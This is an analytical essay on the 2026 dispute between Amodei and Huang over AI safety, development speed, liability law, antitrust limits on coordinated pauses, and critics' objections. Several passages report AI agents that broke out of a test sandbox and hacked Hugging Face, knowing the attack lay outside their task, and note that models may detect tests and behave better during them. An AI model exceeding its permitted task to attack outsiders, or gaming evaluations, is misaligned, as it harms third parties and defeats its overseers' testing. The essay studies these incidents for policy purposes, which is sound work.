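The first step has substance because engineers have methods for making dangerous machines reliable. 虎嗅网 reports that Huang named simulation, extreme stress tests and checks on alignment. Self-driving car developers, for example, build a virtual city and run the driving software through it millions of times. They add rare events, such as a child running out from behind a lorry, record each failure, correct the software and run everything again. This exposes the software to more emergencies in a week than a human driver meets in a lifetime, without anyone getting hurt.

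The events of the summer give this view some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran without safeguards and monitoring it already had. Better engineering practice would probably have prevented the attack or cut it short.

But engineers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software. They choose the training data and how the grader scores answers, and the behaviour emerges from training. They can therefore know every part of the system and still not know what it will do, which is a problem even if the model isn't an alien mind.

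Tests can partly make up for that ignorance, but only within limits. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at one time in August, and at that rate about nine of them would fail. This is tolerable if a failure means a badly written email. It is harder to accept if a failure means an attack on another company.

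The formula also assumes that a system will behave in use as it does in testing. A car cannot change its behaviour because it is being crash-tested, but a capable model may detect a test and behave better during it.

A defender of Huang could rightly reply that these are engineering problems too. Tests that models cannot recognise and tools for looking inside a network would both help, and legislators cannot invent them. But a law may still be needed to make companies use them. Engineers calculate how much weight a floor can hold, and a building code requires the builder to follow their calculation. Huang's first step establishes who has to solve the problem, but not what happens when a company decides not to pay for the solution.

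### Whether speed and safety conflict

Huang has a good case that faster development can help safety. A more capable model can read other agents' transcripts, look for security holes before attackers find them and carry out some alignment experiments. More capable models also give researchers more to study, as Amodei himself argues.

A company that devotes a small share of its computing power to safety can also increase that share without giving up much speed. In the July week that Anthropic measured, it used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research on safety. Doubling that share to 12 percent would have reduced the computing power for everything else from 94 to 88 percent of the total, a cut of about 6 percent. However, safety teams also need experienced people, and that may be what limits their work.

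Whether faster progress helps overall depends on how much of the safety work speeds up with it. Suppose capabilities rise by 12 points a year on some scale and people's ability to control them rises by 8, so the gap widens by 4 points a year. If both rise twice as fast, the gap widens by 4 points in six months. The world reaches a dangerous level of capability sooner but is no less prepared for it.

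Now suppose that half of the safety work, such as training inspectors, investigating incidents and passing laws, takes as long as before. Doubling the speed of the other half makes safety work as a whole only 1.33 times as fast. In six months control improves by about 5.3 points while capabilities rise by 12, so the gap widens by 6.7 points instead of 4. The scale is invented, but on any scale, going faster leaves people less prepared at each level of capability unless safety work speeds up at least as much as everything else.

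Huang could answer that delay also has a cost, and Amodei agrees. World output is about $120 trillion a year. By a rough calculation, if a year's delay cost 0.1 percent of that, or $120 billion, it would have to lower the chance of a $500 billion cyberattack by 24 percentage points to break even. A six-week delay at the same rate would cost about $14 billion and would have to lower the chance by only about 3 points.

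Amodei's botnet scenario could fairly easily justify a delay of weeks, but a delay of one or two years would be justified only if the time were used very effectively or the danger were worse than the botnet. Amodei does have a worse danger in mind, which is that people might lose control of AI altogether. Huang thinks that fear has no basis in science, and this disagreement affects the result more than any estimate of the harm from delay.

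### Holding back an unsafe model

The two men mostly agree on the third step. Both think a developer should hold back a model that looks unsafe, and both expect a company that has lost control to stop. Neither wants the whole industry to halt. Amodei promised that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, which is close to Huang's condition for pausing.

A rule about releases would not have covered the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Huang's advice to pause is broader, because it applies to a company that is out of control at any stage of development. Later in September he went further, saying that AI labs that cannot contain their own experiments should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). Taken literally, this is harsher than anything in Amodei's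 plan.

The problem is that Huang leaves the judgement to the company. At both events, he said a company should pause if it *feels* out of control. OpenAI took about ten days to notice its agents' attacks and did not feel out of control during that time, so Huang's rule would not have required it to pause.

Huang might say that engineers can fix this too by building better alarms. But a company also has to be willing to act on them, and OpenAI had seen some warning signs in May and resumed testing. Amodei's embedded evaluators could not stop a company either, but they could tell the company and everyone else that it had lost control. Huang's argument gives companies no reason to refuse such evaluators, though he presumably would not want a law to require them.

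The rule against releasing an unsafe product matters most for open-weight models, which Huang promotes as a counterweight to the closed labs. A developer cannot recall published weights the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, so it has to make sure the model is safe before releasing it.

### Markets and existing law

The fourth step in Huang's argument is that companies already have reasons to be careful. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, Ingham (2026) summarises Huang as believing that market forces can manage the risks of AI. This is quite plausible for the customers at Dreamforce. A bank that buys an AI agent can test it, demand guarantees in the contract and move to another supplier if the agent leaks its data.

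Hugging Face, by contrast, had not hired the agents that attacked it, so it had no contract with OpenAI to cancel. OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected, so those customers had little reason to leave. Markets generally do a poor job of preventing harm to people outside the transaction. A factory's customers, for example, rarely stop buying because it pollutes a river.

InternetUA's *Закони не потрібні* (2026) reports that Huang thinks current product liability law already covers all the potential risks, and 虎嗅网 also mentions such law in its paraphrase. In the direct quotations from the interview, Huang mentions only market forces, so he may have said less about liability than these accounts suggest. Benioff relied on liability law more openly. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) reports his message as "regulate yourselves or get sued".

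The threat of a lawsuit has advantages over regulation. Lawmakers do not have to predict which precautions will work, because each company looks for the cheapest way to avoid causing harm. The penalties can also be large. InternetUA mentions an $18 billion penalty against Meta in connection with lawsuits over harm from chatbots and social networks.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. People injured by a product, including bystanders who did not buy it, can usually sue the manufacturer over a manufacturing defect, a dangerous design or a missing warning. For a manufacturing defect, they generally do not have to prove that the company was careless.

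Product liability law fits AI badly. Courts developed it for physical goods and disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed after the death of a teenage user, but that ruling does not bind other courts. The law also mainly covers injury and property damage. Cyberattacks mostly cause purely financial losses, such as a week's lost business, which it usually excludes.

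Another problem is that product liability applies to things a company sells or otherwise distributes, and OpenAI was only using its prototype internally. Hugging Face would probably have had to sue for negligence, which means proving that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. It might have had a decent case, since OpenAI later admitted that it had not applied its monitoring software to the test. But most of that evidence came from OpenAI, and Hugging Face did not know whom to sue when it first disclosed the attack.

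The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, would be an awkward substitute. It targets people who break into computers intentionally, and although it lets some victims sue, the provision that allows those suits expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

Even a perfect liability law would have trouble with a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause damage *D*, and the developer's assets are *A*, its expected bill is

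*p* × min(*D*, *A*)

Suppose *D* is $500 billion, *A* is $100 billion, and a precaution would lower the yearly chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $1 billion to the developer. If it costs $2 billion, a company that thinks only of its own money will not take it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

A developer with a trillion dollars to lose would have to pay the full amount in this example, so the problem is smaller for the richest companies. A legislature could make the others buy insurance, as most American states do with drivers, though that would be a new law. Liability is a reasonable answer to harms that are frequent, moderate in size and easy to trace, but the accidents Amodei fears most are none of these.

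### How cars and aircraft became safer

Both men compared AI to cars. Amodei described a carmaker that checks its own brakes after a rival's accident. Huang, in 虎嗅网's paraphrase, said the car industry has always run its engines at full speed while fitting crash beams and airbags. The history of those devices is a fair test of his argument because engineers, regulators and courts all had a part in it.

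Engineers usually improved safety before regulators did. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. Road deaths in the United States had already fallen from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, before there were any federal safety standards for cars. Better vehicles helped, as did better roads, driver licensing and medical care.

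But the belt did little good in cars that lacked one or for drivers who didn't wear it. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal standards required belts in new cars from 1968. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven used them. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts in 1984, other states followed, and these laws eventually raised use to about 90 percent, even though the invention itself had not changed.

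The airbag is a worse example for Huang. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then withdrew the option because few people bought it. The government ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic belts, but cancelled the order in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful and wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Congress required front airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. Manufacturers had known how to build them for more than two decades, but for much of that time neither the market nor the threat of lawsuits led them to install airbags in most cars.

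By the 2010s the death rate was a little above 1 per 100 million miles. Engineering and regulation both contributed, but their credit is hard to divide because the rules mostly spread devices that engineers had already invented. Regulators were also often slow. Carmakers began selling electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, in 1995, but the United States did not require it in all new cars until the 2012 model year.

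Aviation, which Amodei used as his model in June, has stricter rules than the car industry. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting the standards, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers. The aviation industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because its leaders thought few people would fly until they trusted the aircraft. The rules also cover testing before an aircraft goes on sale. Test flights in the United States have to take place over open water or thinly populated areas, because a test can kill bystanders. AI has no equivalent rule, though the Hugging Face attack was also a testing accident that harmed outsiders.

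Regulation can fail too. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the approval of Boeing's 737 Max to Boeing's own staff before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that knew less than the companies could make the same mistake.

The comparison counts against Huang's claim that safety needs no new laws, but it also offers little support for pacing. Carmakers and aircraft makers can improve their engines without agreeing on a speed limit for that work, provided that each product passes its safety tests. This requirement is close to what Amodei proposed in June and much less than he proposed in September.

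Amodei could answer that cars became safer because people studied an enormous number of crashes, each of which did limited damage. If a single AI accident could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or worse, society may not get the chance to learn from it and try again. An AI model might also design its successor, which a car can't do. These are good reasons to treat AI more strictly than cars, but they depend on forecasts that Huang rejects.

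### New laws, a common slowdown and China

Huang concludes that there should be no new laws and that AI development should proceed at maximum speed. These claims need separate arguments, because a government could pass safety laws without limiting the pace of development, and companies could agree to slow down without any new law apart from the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants.

The proposals before Congress in September differed greatly, according to 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (2026). Senator Sanders wanted to halt work on superintelligence until federal safety rules were in place. Another bill would have required the National Security Agency to plan how to stop foreign powers from stealing AI technology. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would have required developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut them down. It would also have let the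 Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of escaping control in a way that might cause a catastrophe.

The Sanders bill is incompatible with running as fast as possible, but the kill switch bill is mostly compatible with it. A company can follow Huang's advice to pause only if it can switch its systems off, and the kill switch bill would ensure that it could. Huang could reasonably object to letting a government department decide on a shutdown, since officials might panic or use the power against a company they disliked. That objection is a reason to draft the law carefully, but it doesn't justify ruling out all new laws, as Huang did.

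Like Huang, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that AI companies should mainly manage safety themselves, according to 凤凰网. For Trump, competition with China was a large part of the reason. That competition is a better argument against a slowdown than against safety laws. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the American lead would shrink, and the first company to build a very powerful system might be outside the authority of American law.

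Amodei accepts this, so he would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. He would also protect that lead with export controls on chips. Huang, by contrast, has long argued that Nvidia should be able to sell more chips in China and that it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If the race is as important as Trump said on the telephone, Huang's policy is risky too, because the chips would also speed up Chinese AI development.

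A safety test that takes a few weeks would reduce the lead much less than a slowdown of a year or two. The United States could also apply the test to Chinese models sold in America. Some of the danger does not depend on which country is ahead, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in either country can attack computers in the other. According to InternetUA, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the All-In Summit that the United States and China should care equally about AI safety because cyberattacks and uncontrolled algorithms threaten them both.

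## Altman's objection and the problem of slowing alone

Later on 15 September, Sam Altman told Benioff that a company should act responsibly whether or not its rivals do. Some companies were saying they would be responsible only if others were too, which Altman called part of the problem. He said the public would rather know that a company will do the safe thing unconditionally, according to 钛媒体's *Altman 对话 Benioff*. Herrera places this interview at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts, away from the hall where Amodei and Huang had spoken that morning.

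Altman also said that "the world is right to be afraid", referring to the fear that a few AI companies could gain undue influence over the economy and push their worldview on people (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). The other big danger he named was an accident in which people lose control of an AI system. He called the Hugging Face attack the worst accident OpenAI had experienced and blamed it on a failure of alignment, since nobody had taught the model that a high test score did not justify breaking out and hacking.

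Abril reports that Altman called for more rigorous security measures. In 钛媒体's account, he wanted the industry to stop patching holes one at a time and use defensive AI agents to monitor systems continuously. 赵 reports in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望* that he was still "very confident" that the industry could develop AI safely. He thought some accidents were unavoidable and wanted companies to report them openly, as airlines do. He said a company that could no longer proceed safely should be ready to slow down or even stop.

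Benioff told reporters afterwards that the labs could set their own pace and must be held accountable, Stanciuc writes. Benioff declined to tell Herrera whether governments should regulate AI companies, but suggested a public ranking of companies by their ethical standards. He said that only the companies "know what's going on in their lab". If so, outsiders can hold a company to account only after something has gone wrong, unless it gives them access earlier, as Amodei proposed.

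虎嗅网 took Altman's objection as a dig at Amodei. The dig is only partly fair, because Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. But Anthropic's February policy and June post had both made a pause depend on other developers. OpenAI had a similar condition, writing in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition also influenced OpenAI's research focus. 钛媒体 reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September 2026 that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

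### A game between two companies

In July, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A small game with invented numbers shows how this happens. Companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B slows | B races |
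|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed.

The game so far leaves out accidents. Suppose a company that races also faces an expected accident loss *L*, the chance of an accident multiplied by the company's loss if one happens. Its payoff from racing is then 5 − *L* if the other company slows and 2 − *L* if the other company races too.

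| Expected loss | If B slows, A gets | If B races, A gets | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | 4 by slowing, 5 by racing | 0 by slowing, 2 by racing | Race |
| *L* = 1.5 | 4 by slowing, 3.5 by racing | 0 by slowing, 0.5 by racing | Do the same as B |
| *L* = 3 | 4 by slowing, 2 by racing | 0 by slowing, −1 by racing | Slow |

When *L* is 1.5, the decision depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* to A on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2 − *L*. A should slow if

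*q* > 2 − *L*

With *L* at 1.5, A needs to be more than 50 percent sure that B will slow, and with *L* at 1.2, more than 80 percent sure. Two companies that both want to slow down may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

Anthropic's conditional promise to pause fits *L* = 1.5. A company that saw no risk to itself would have no reason to keep such a promise, because it would gain by racing once its rivals slowed. The July employee statement, whose signers said that competition discouraged anyone from slowing alone, fits either *L* = 0 or *L* = 1.5.

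Altman's demand for unconditional safety makes sense as self-interest if *L* is 3. OpenAI paused training in July without waiting for anyone, as a company might after an accident had raised its estimate of the loss. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a similar view. According to Herrera, he wrote on the day of the conference that AI labs have a natural incentive to make safe AI.

Huang would probably reject the table. He agrees that a company that has lost control should stop, which is the *L* = 3 case, but he does not accept that companies get only 2 each when they all race. If they got 6 each, they would have no coordination problem.

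Altman may also have meant a duty, which the game leaves out. In 钛媒体's account, he said the world should be able to trust OpenAI to do the right thing because it is right. Such a duty might apply even when slowing costs a company money. His objection is compatible with Amodei's plan, because a company that slows whatever its rivals do still gets 4 if they slow and 0 if they race, so it has good reason to want them to slow too.

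### When outsiders bear the loss

A company that causes an accident rarely bears the full loss. Suppose the total expected loss is 3, but the company bears only half and outsiders bear the rest. The company then acts as if *L* were 1.5 and slows only if it trusts its rival to slow too. If it bears 30 percent, it acts as if *L* were 0.9 and races whatever its rival does. Both companies then race, each gets 1.1, and outsiders lose a total of 4.2.

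The Hugging Face attack was partly like this. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion and had to clean up after it, while OpenAI was embarrassed and its training stopped for weeks.

Benioff was calling for accountability to make companies bear a larger share of the loss. Lawsuits would do this directly, and his ethics list might do it a little by affecting companies' reputations. Neither would do much about an accident too large for the company to pay for. Altman was in effect asking companies to treat the whole loss as their own, even if they would never have to pay it. Some may, but rivals and the public cannot tell from a speech which ones do.

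### What evaluators, a third company and China change

Embedded evaluators would let companies check on each other. If *L* is 1.5, that might be enough even though it would not change the payoffs, because slowing is A's best choice once it has good evidence that B is slowing.

If *L* is 0, evidence alone does not help, because a company that knows its rival has slowed does better by racing. Evaluators help only by letting the rival respond. Suppose the companies choose again every month, and each will race if it finds that the other has been racing. A company that cheats gains 1 point a month until evaluators notice, since it gets 5 instead of 4. After that it loses 2 points a month, since it gets 2 instead of 4. If evaluators notice after two months, one month of losses cancels the gain. If they notice after a year, cancelling the gain takes six months, and by then the company that cheated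 may have a lead that nobody can close. Evaluators would therefore have to work faster as AI development speeds up.

Agreement is harder with more than two companies. Suppose that one racing company is enough to leave all the slow ones with nothing, and that each company has an 80 percent chance of slowing, independently of the others. With *L* at 1.5, slowing makes sense for a company only if the chance that all its rivals will slow is above 50 percent. With one rival, that chance is 80 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each have four American rivals, which lowers it to 41 percent, so evaluators in three of the five companies might not be enough.

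A Chinese developer that American evaluators cannot inspect makes slowing down harder. If it races whatever anyone else does, American companies always face a rival that races, and they slow only if *L* is above 2. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared ceding the lead to China, where open-weight models were catching up. The game overstates this threat while the American lead lasts. A Chinese company may also fear accidents enough to slow down on its own.

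### Earlier schemes for pausing together

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed the race by saying that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter doesn't define such a project or say how close it must be, beyond suggesting a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could easily decide that no rival qualified.

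The 2023 open letter asked every lab to stop at once, on a date unrelated to what any particular model could do. Six months later, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that a test result would trigger:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
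3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, so Alaga and Schuett wanted companies never to publish the weights of frontier models. But Altman said at Dreamforce that nobody should stop open models, although he thought some would soon be able to do serious damage.

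The third step deals with the worst outcome in the game, in which a company finds a danger, pauses alone and gets 0 while its rival gets 5. That outcome gives companies a reason not to look very hard for dangers. A company loses much less by being honest if its rivals have to pause as well. But the rivals then have a reason to argue that their models are not similar to the dangerous one, and a company that is behind might welcome a failure that stops the leaders.

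Alaga and Schuett left two hard questions open: how dangerous a model would have to be to trigger a pause, and what would make two models similar. They focused on capabilities and left alignment tests for later work. The July attack involved both capabilities and alignment, since the agents could hack and were willing to. A version of the scheme that covered such cases might have required OpenAI to pause its models and Anthropic and Google to pause similar ones.

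### Why an agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without applying this test, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead argues that a court might treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Pacing is milder than a pause, but an agreed limit on how fast companies improve their products still restricts what customers can buy.

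Safety may not be a valid defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price argued that cheap bids would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company that relied on this would risk years in court and damages of three times the loss.

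He also compares the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual agreement | Companies promise one another to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | In between |
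| Legal duty | The government requires the tests and pauses | Very low, because companies are obeying the law |

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A voluntary pause, which is close to what Altman asked for, is lawful, but in the game it works only if each company sufficiently fears an accident or trusts its rivals.

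On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't accuse the companies of inventing the danger. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

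The public statements are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. American courts generally require more than proof that competitors said or did similar things. The other companies' leaders had welcomed Amodei's essay, but none of the four companies had announced a limit on its pace of development. The plaintiffs' argument about what the companies knew is stronger. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

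### What governments could allow

Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

Congress could also protect voluntary agreements. An existing law on joint research requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary limits tied to a specific danger. A 2015 law gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberthreats, and Felstead suggests a similar one for AI risks. That would help companies warn one another about an incident like July's, but it would not let them agree on a pace of development.

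The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Such assurance would protect companies less than the waiver Amodei wants, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

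In November, most of the panel of antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. Altman's fear of a few companies having too much power is another reason to oppose an exemption, because an agreement among the leading labs on how fast AI may advance would give them more power.

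The companies have not been consistent about whether they need an exemption to coordinate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that he saw no need for one, according to 钛媒体. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

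Companies may be able to do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the dispute suggests. Shared tests and incident reports are much easier to defend legally than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

### The talks on a standards body

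Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a body to set safety standards before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on the day of Dreamforce, and that Lehane said the three companies had been talking for several weeks.

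By late September the planned body had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

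Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its power depends heavily on the government. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves most of its rules. Because of that supervision, courts have protected some of the securities industry's rules from antitrust suits. An AI body without government oversight would lack both compulsory membership and that protection.

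The standards body could not make Meta join, for example, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The three companies could still agree on how to test models and report accidents, and each could then decide for itself to hold back a model that failed. If they used the body to agree on how fast to improve their models, they would take the legal risk that Felstead describes, and Meta could still improve its own models as fast as it liked.

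## Critics of the slowdown call and the interests on both sides

Many critics of Amodei's essay suspected him of exaggerating the danger, protecting Anthropic, or both, but they agree on little else. Some think today's AI is too weak to threaten anyone, while others think Anthropic is building something it may not be able to control.

### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In a September post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), he recalled that in 2019 Amodei had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to publish openly. "I made fun of them then," LeCun wrote. "Everyone should make fun of them now."

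LeCun went further in November, after someone posted a video of Amodei telling the US Senate in 2023 that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. He accused Amodei of having always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

LeCun is largely right about GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei was vice president of research, feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) notes that New Scientist called these fears overblown the day after the announcement. It also cites a Cornell University test in which text from the version OpenAI published in August 2019 scored 6.72 out of 10 for credibility and text from the full version scored 6.91, so the last three months of delay probably prevented very little.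 No flood of fake news followed the full release. However, OpenAI had said from the start that it was unsure whether holding the model back was right.

That failed warning is a reason to trust Amodei's forecasts less, including his botnet forecast. But in 2026 Amodei could point to an attack that outside researchers had documented, while OpenAI in 2019 was guessing what people might do with a text generator.

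LeCun blames that attack on bad engineering. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". OpenAI's own account mostly supports him. His claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is less convincing, because many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

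Faisal reports that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open models. The Senate testimony shows only that Amodei considers open weights riskier. Still, his June proposal would let a government block any large model that failed its safety tests. A developer that gives up control of its weights might find those tests harder to pass, so such a law could restrict open models without mentioning them. LeCun also has a stake in this argument because he chairs AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to large language models.

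### Whether the warnings are publicity

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, called the executives' warnings "self-serving" the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Griffing (2026), in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, covered the post, and Mark (2026), in *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger*, reproduces its four objections:

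1. Large language models are not AI and will not become artificial general intelligence, so there is no AI to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up quickly, and slowing down benefits the companies already in front.
3. Companies need hype to sell shares to the public, and claiming to be dangerously good is hype.
4. The executives need cover because growth is slowing anyway and their share sales look likely to be postponed.

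The first objection is mostly about what to call these systems. Whatever their name, they could complete far more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in November 2026 than a year earlier, and companies could have improved them more slowly.

The fourth objection fits Anthropic poorly, since the company's revenue rose steeply in early 2026 and its share sale went ahead in November. It fits OpenAI better, because Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, as 东方财富网's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏？“大空头”伯里炮轰* (2026) notes. But Altman also gave safety as a reason, and the postponed listing can't show which reason mattered more.

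LeCun disagrees with Burry about the publicity. He told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Yet according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), he had said in May that AI executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Both remarks could be true, because a warning can frighten the public and still impress investors.

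Share sales also make a company's warnings weaker evidence of what it believes. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would describe the possible end of civilisation in the risk section of a share prospectus. American companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits. A company that feared a catastrophe would include the warning, but a company with careful lawyers might include it without that fear.

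Newcomer, a technology newsletter, argued in June that Anthropic's call for regulation was good marketing because it was sincere. This is more plausible than Burry's version. A bank that wants AI to handle its customers' accounts may well prefer a supplier that worries openly about accidents, and the supplier can profit from that worry even if it is sincere.

Burry also has money at stake. 东方财富网 reports that he has disclosed bets against Nvidia and other AI shares and sells a paid newsletter. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports that by October he was hoping for a market crash that would stop the OpenAI and Anthropic listings. He gains if investors lose faith in AI, but a real slowdown would probably also help his bet by hurting Nvidia's shares, so his financial interest doesn't explain why he opposed one.

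### Present harms and industry rules

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the executives are talking about the wrong dangers. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Amodei, Altman and Musk market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

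Slashdot notes that the harms Gebru has in mind include autonomous weapons and the environmental damage from data centres, which she discussed with Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. Two days after Amodei's essay, Lennard (2026) made a similar case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard argued that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and military AI, while technology executives grow very rich.

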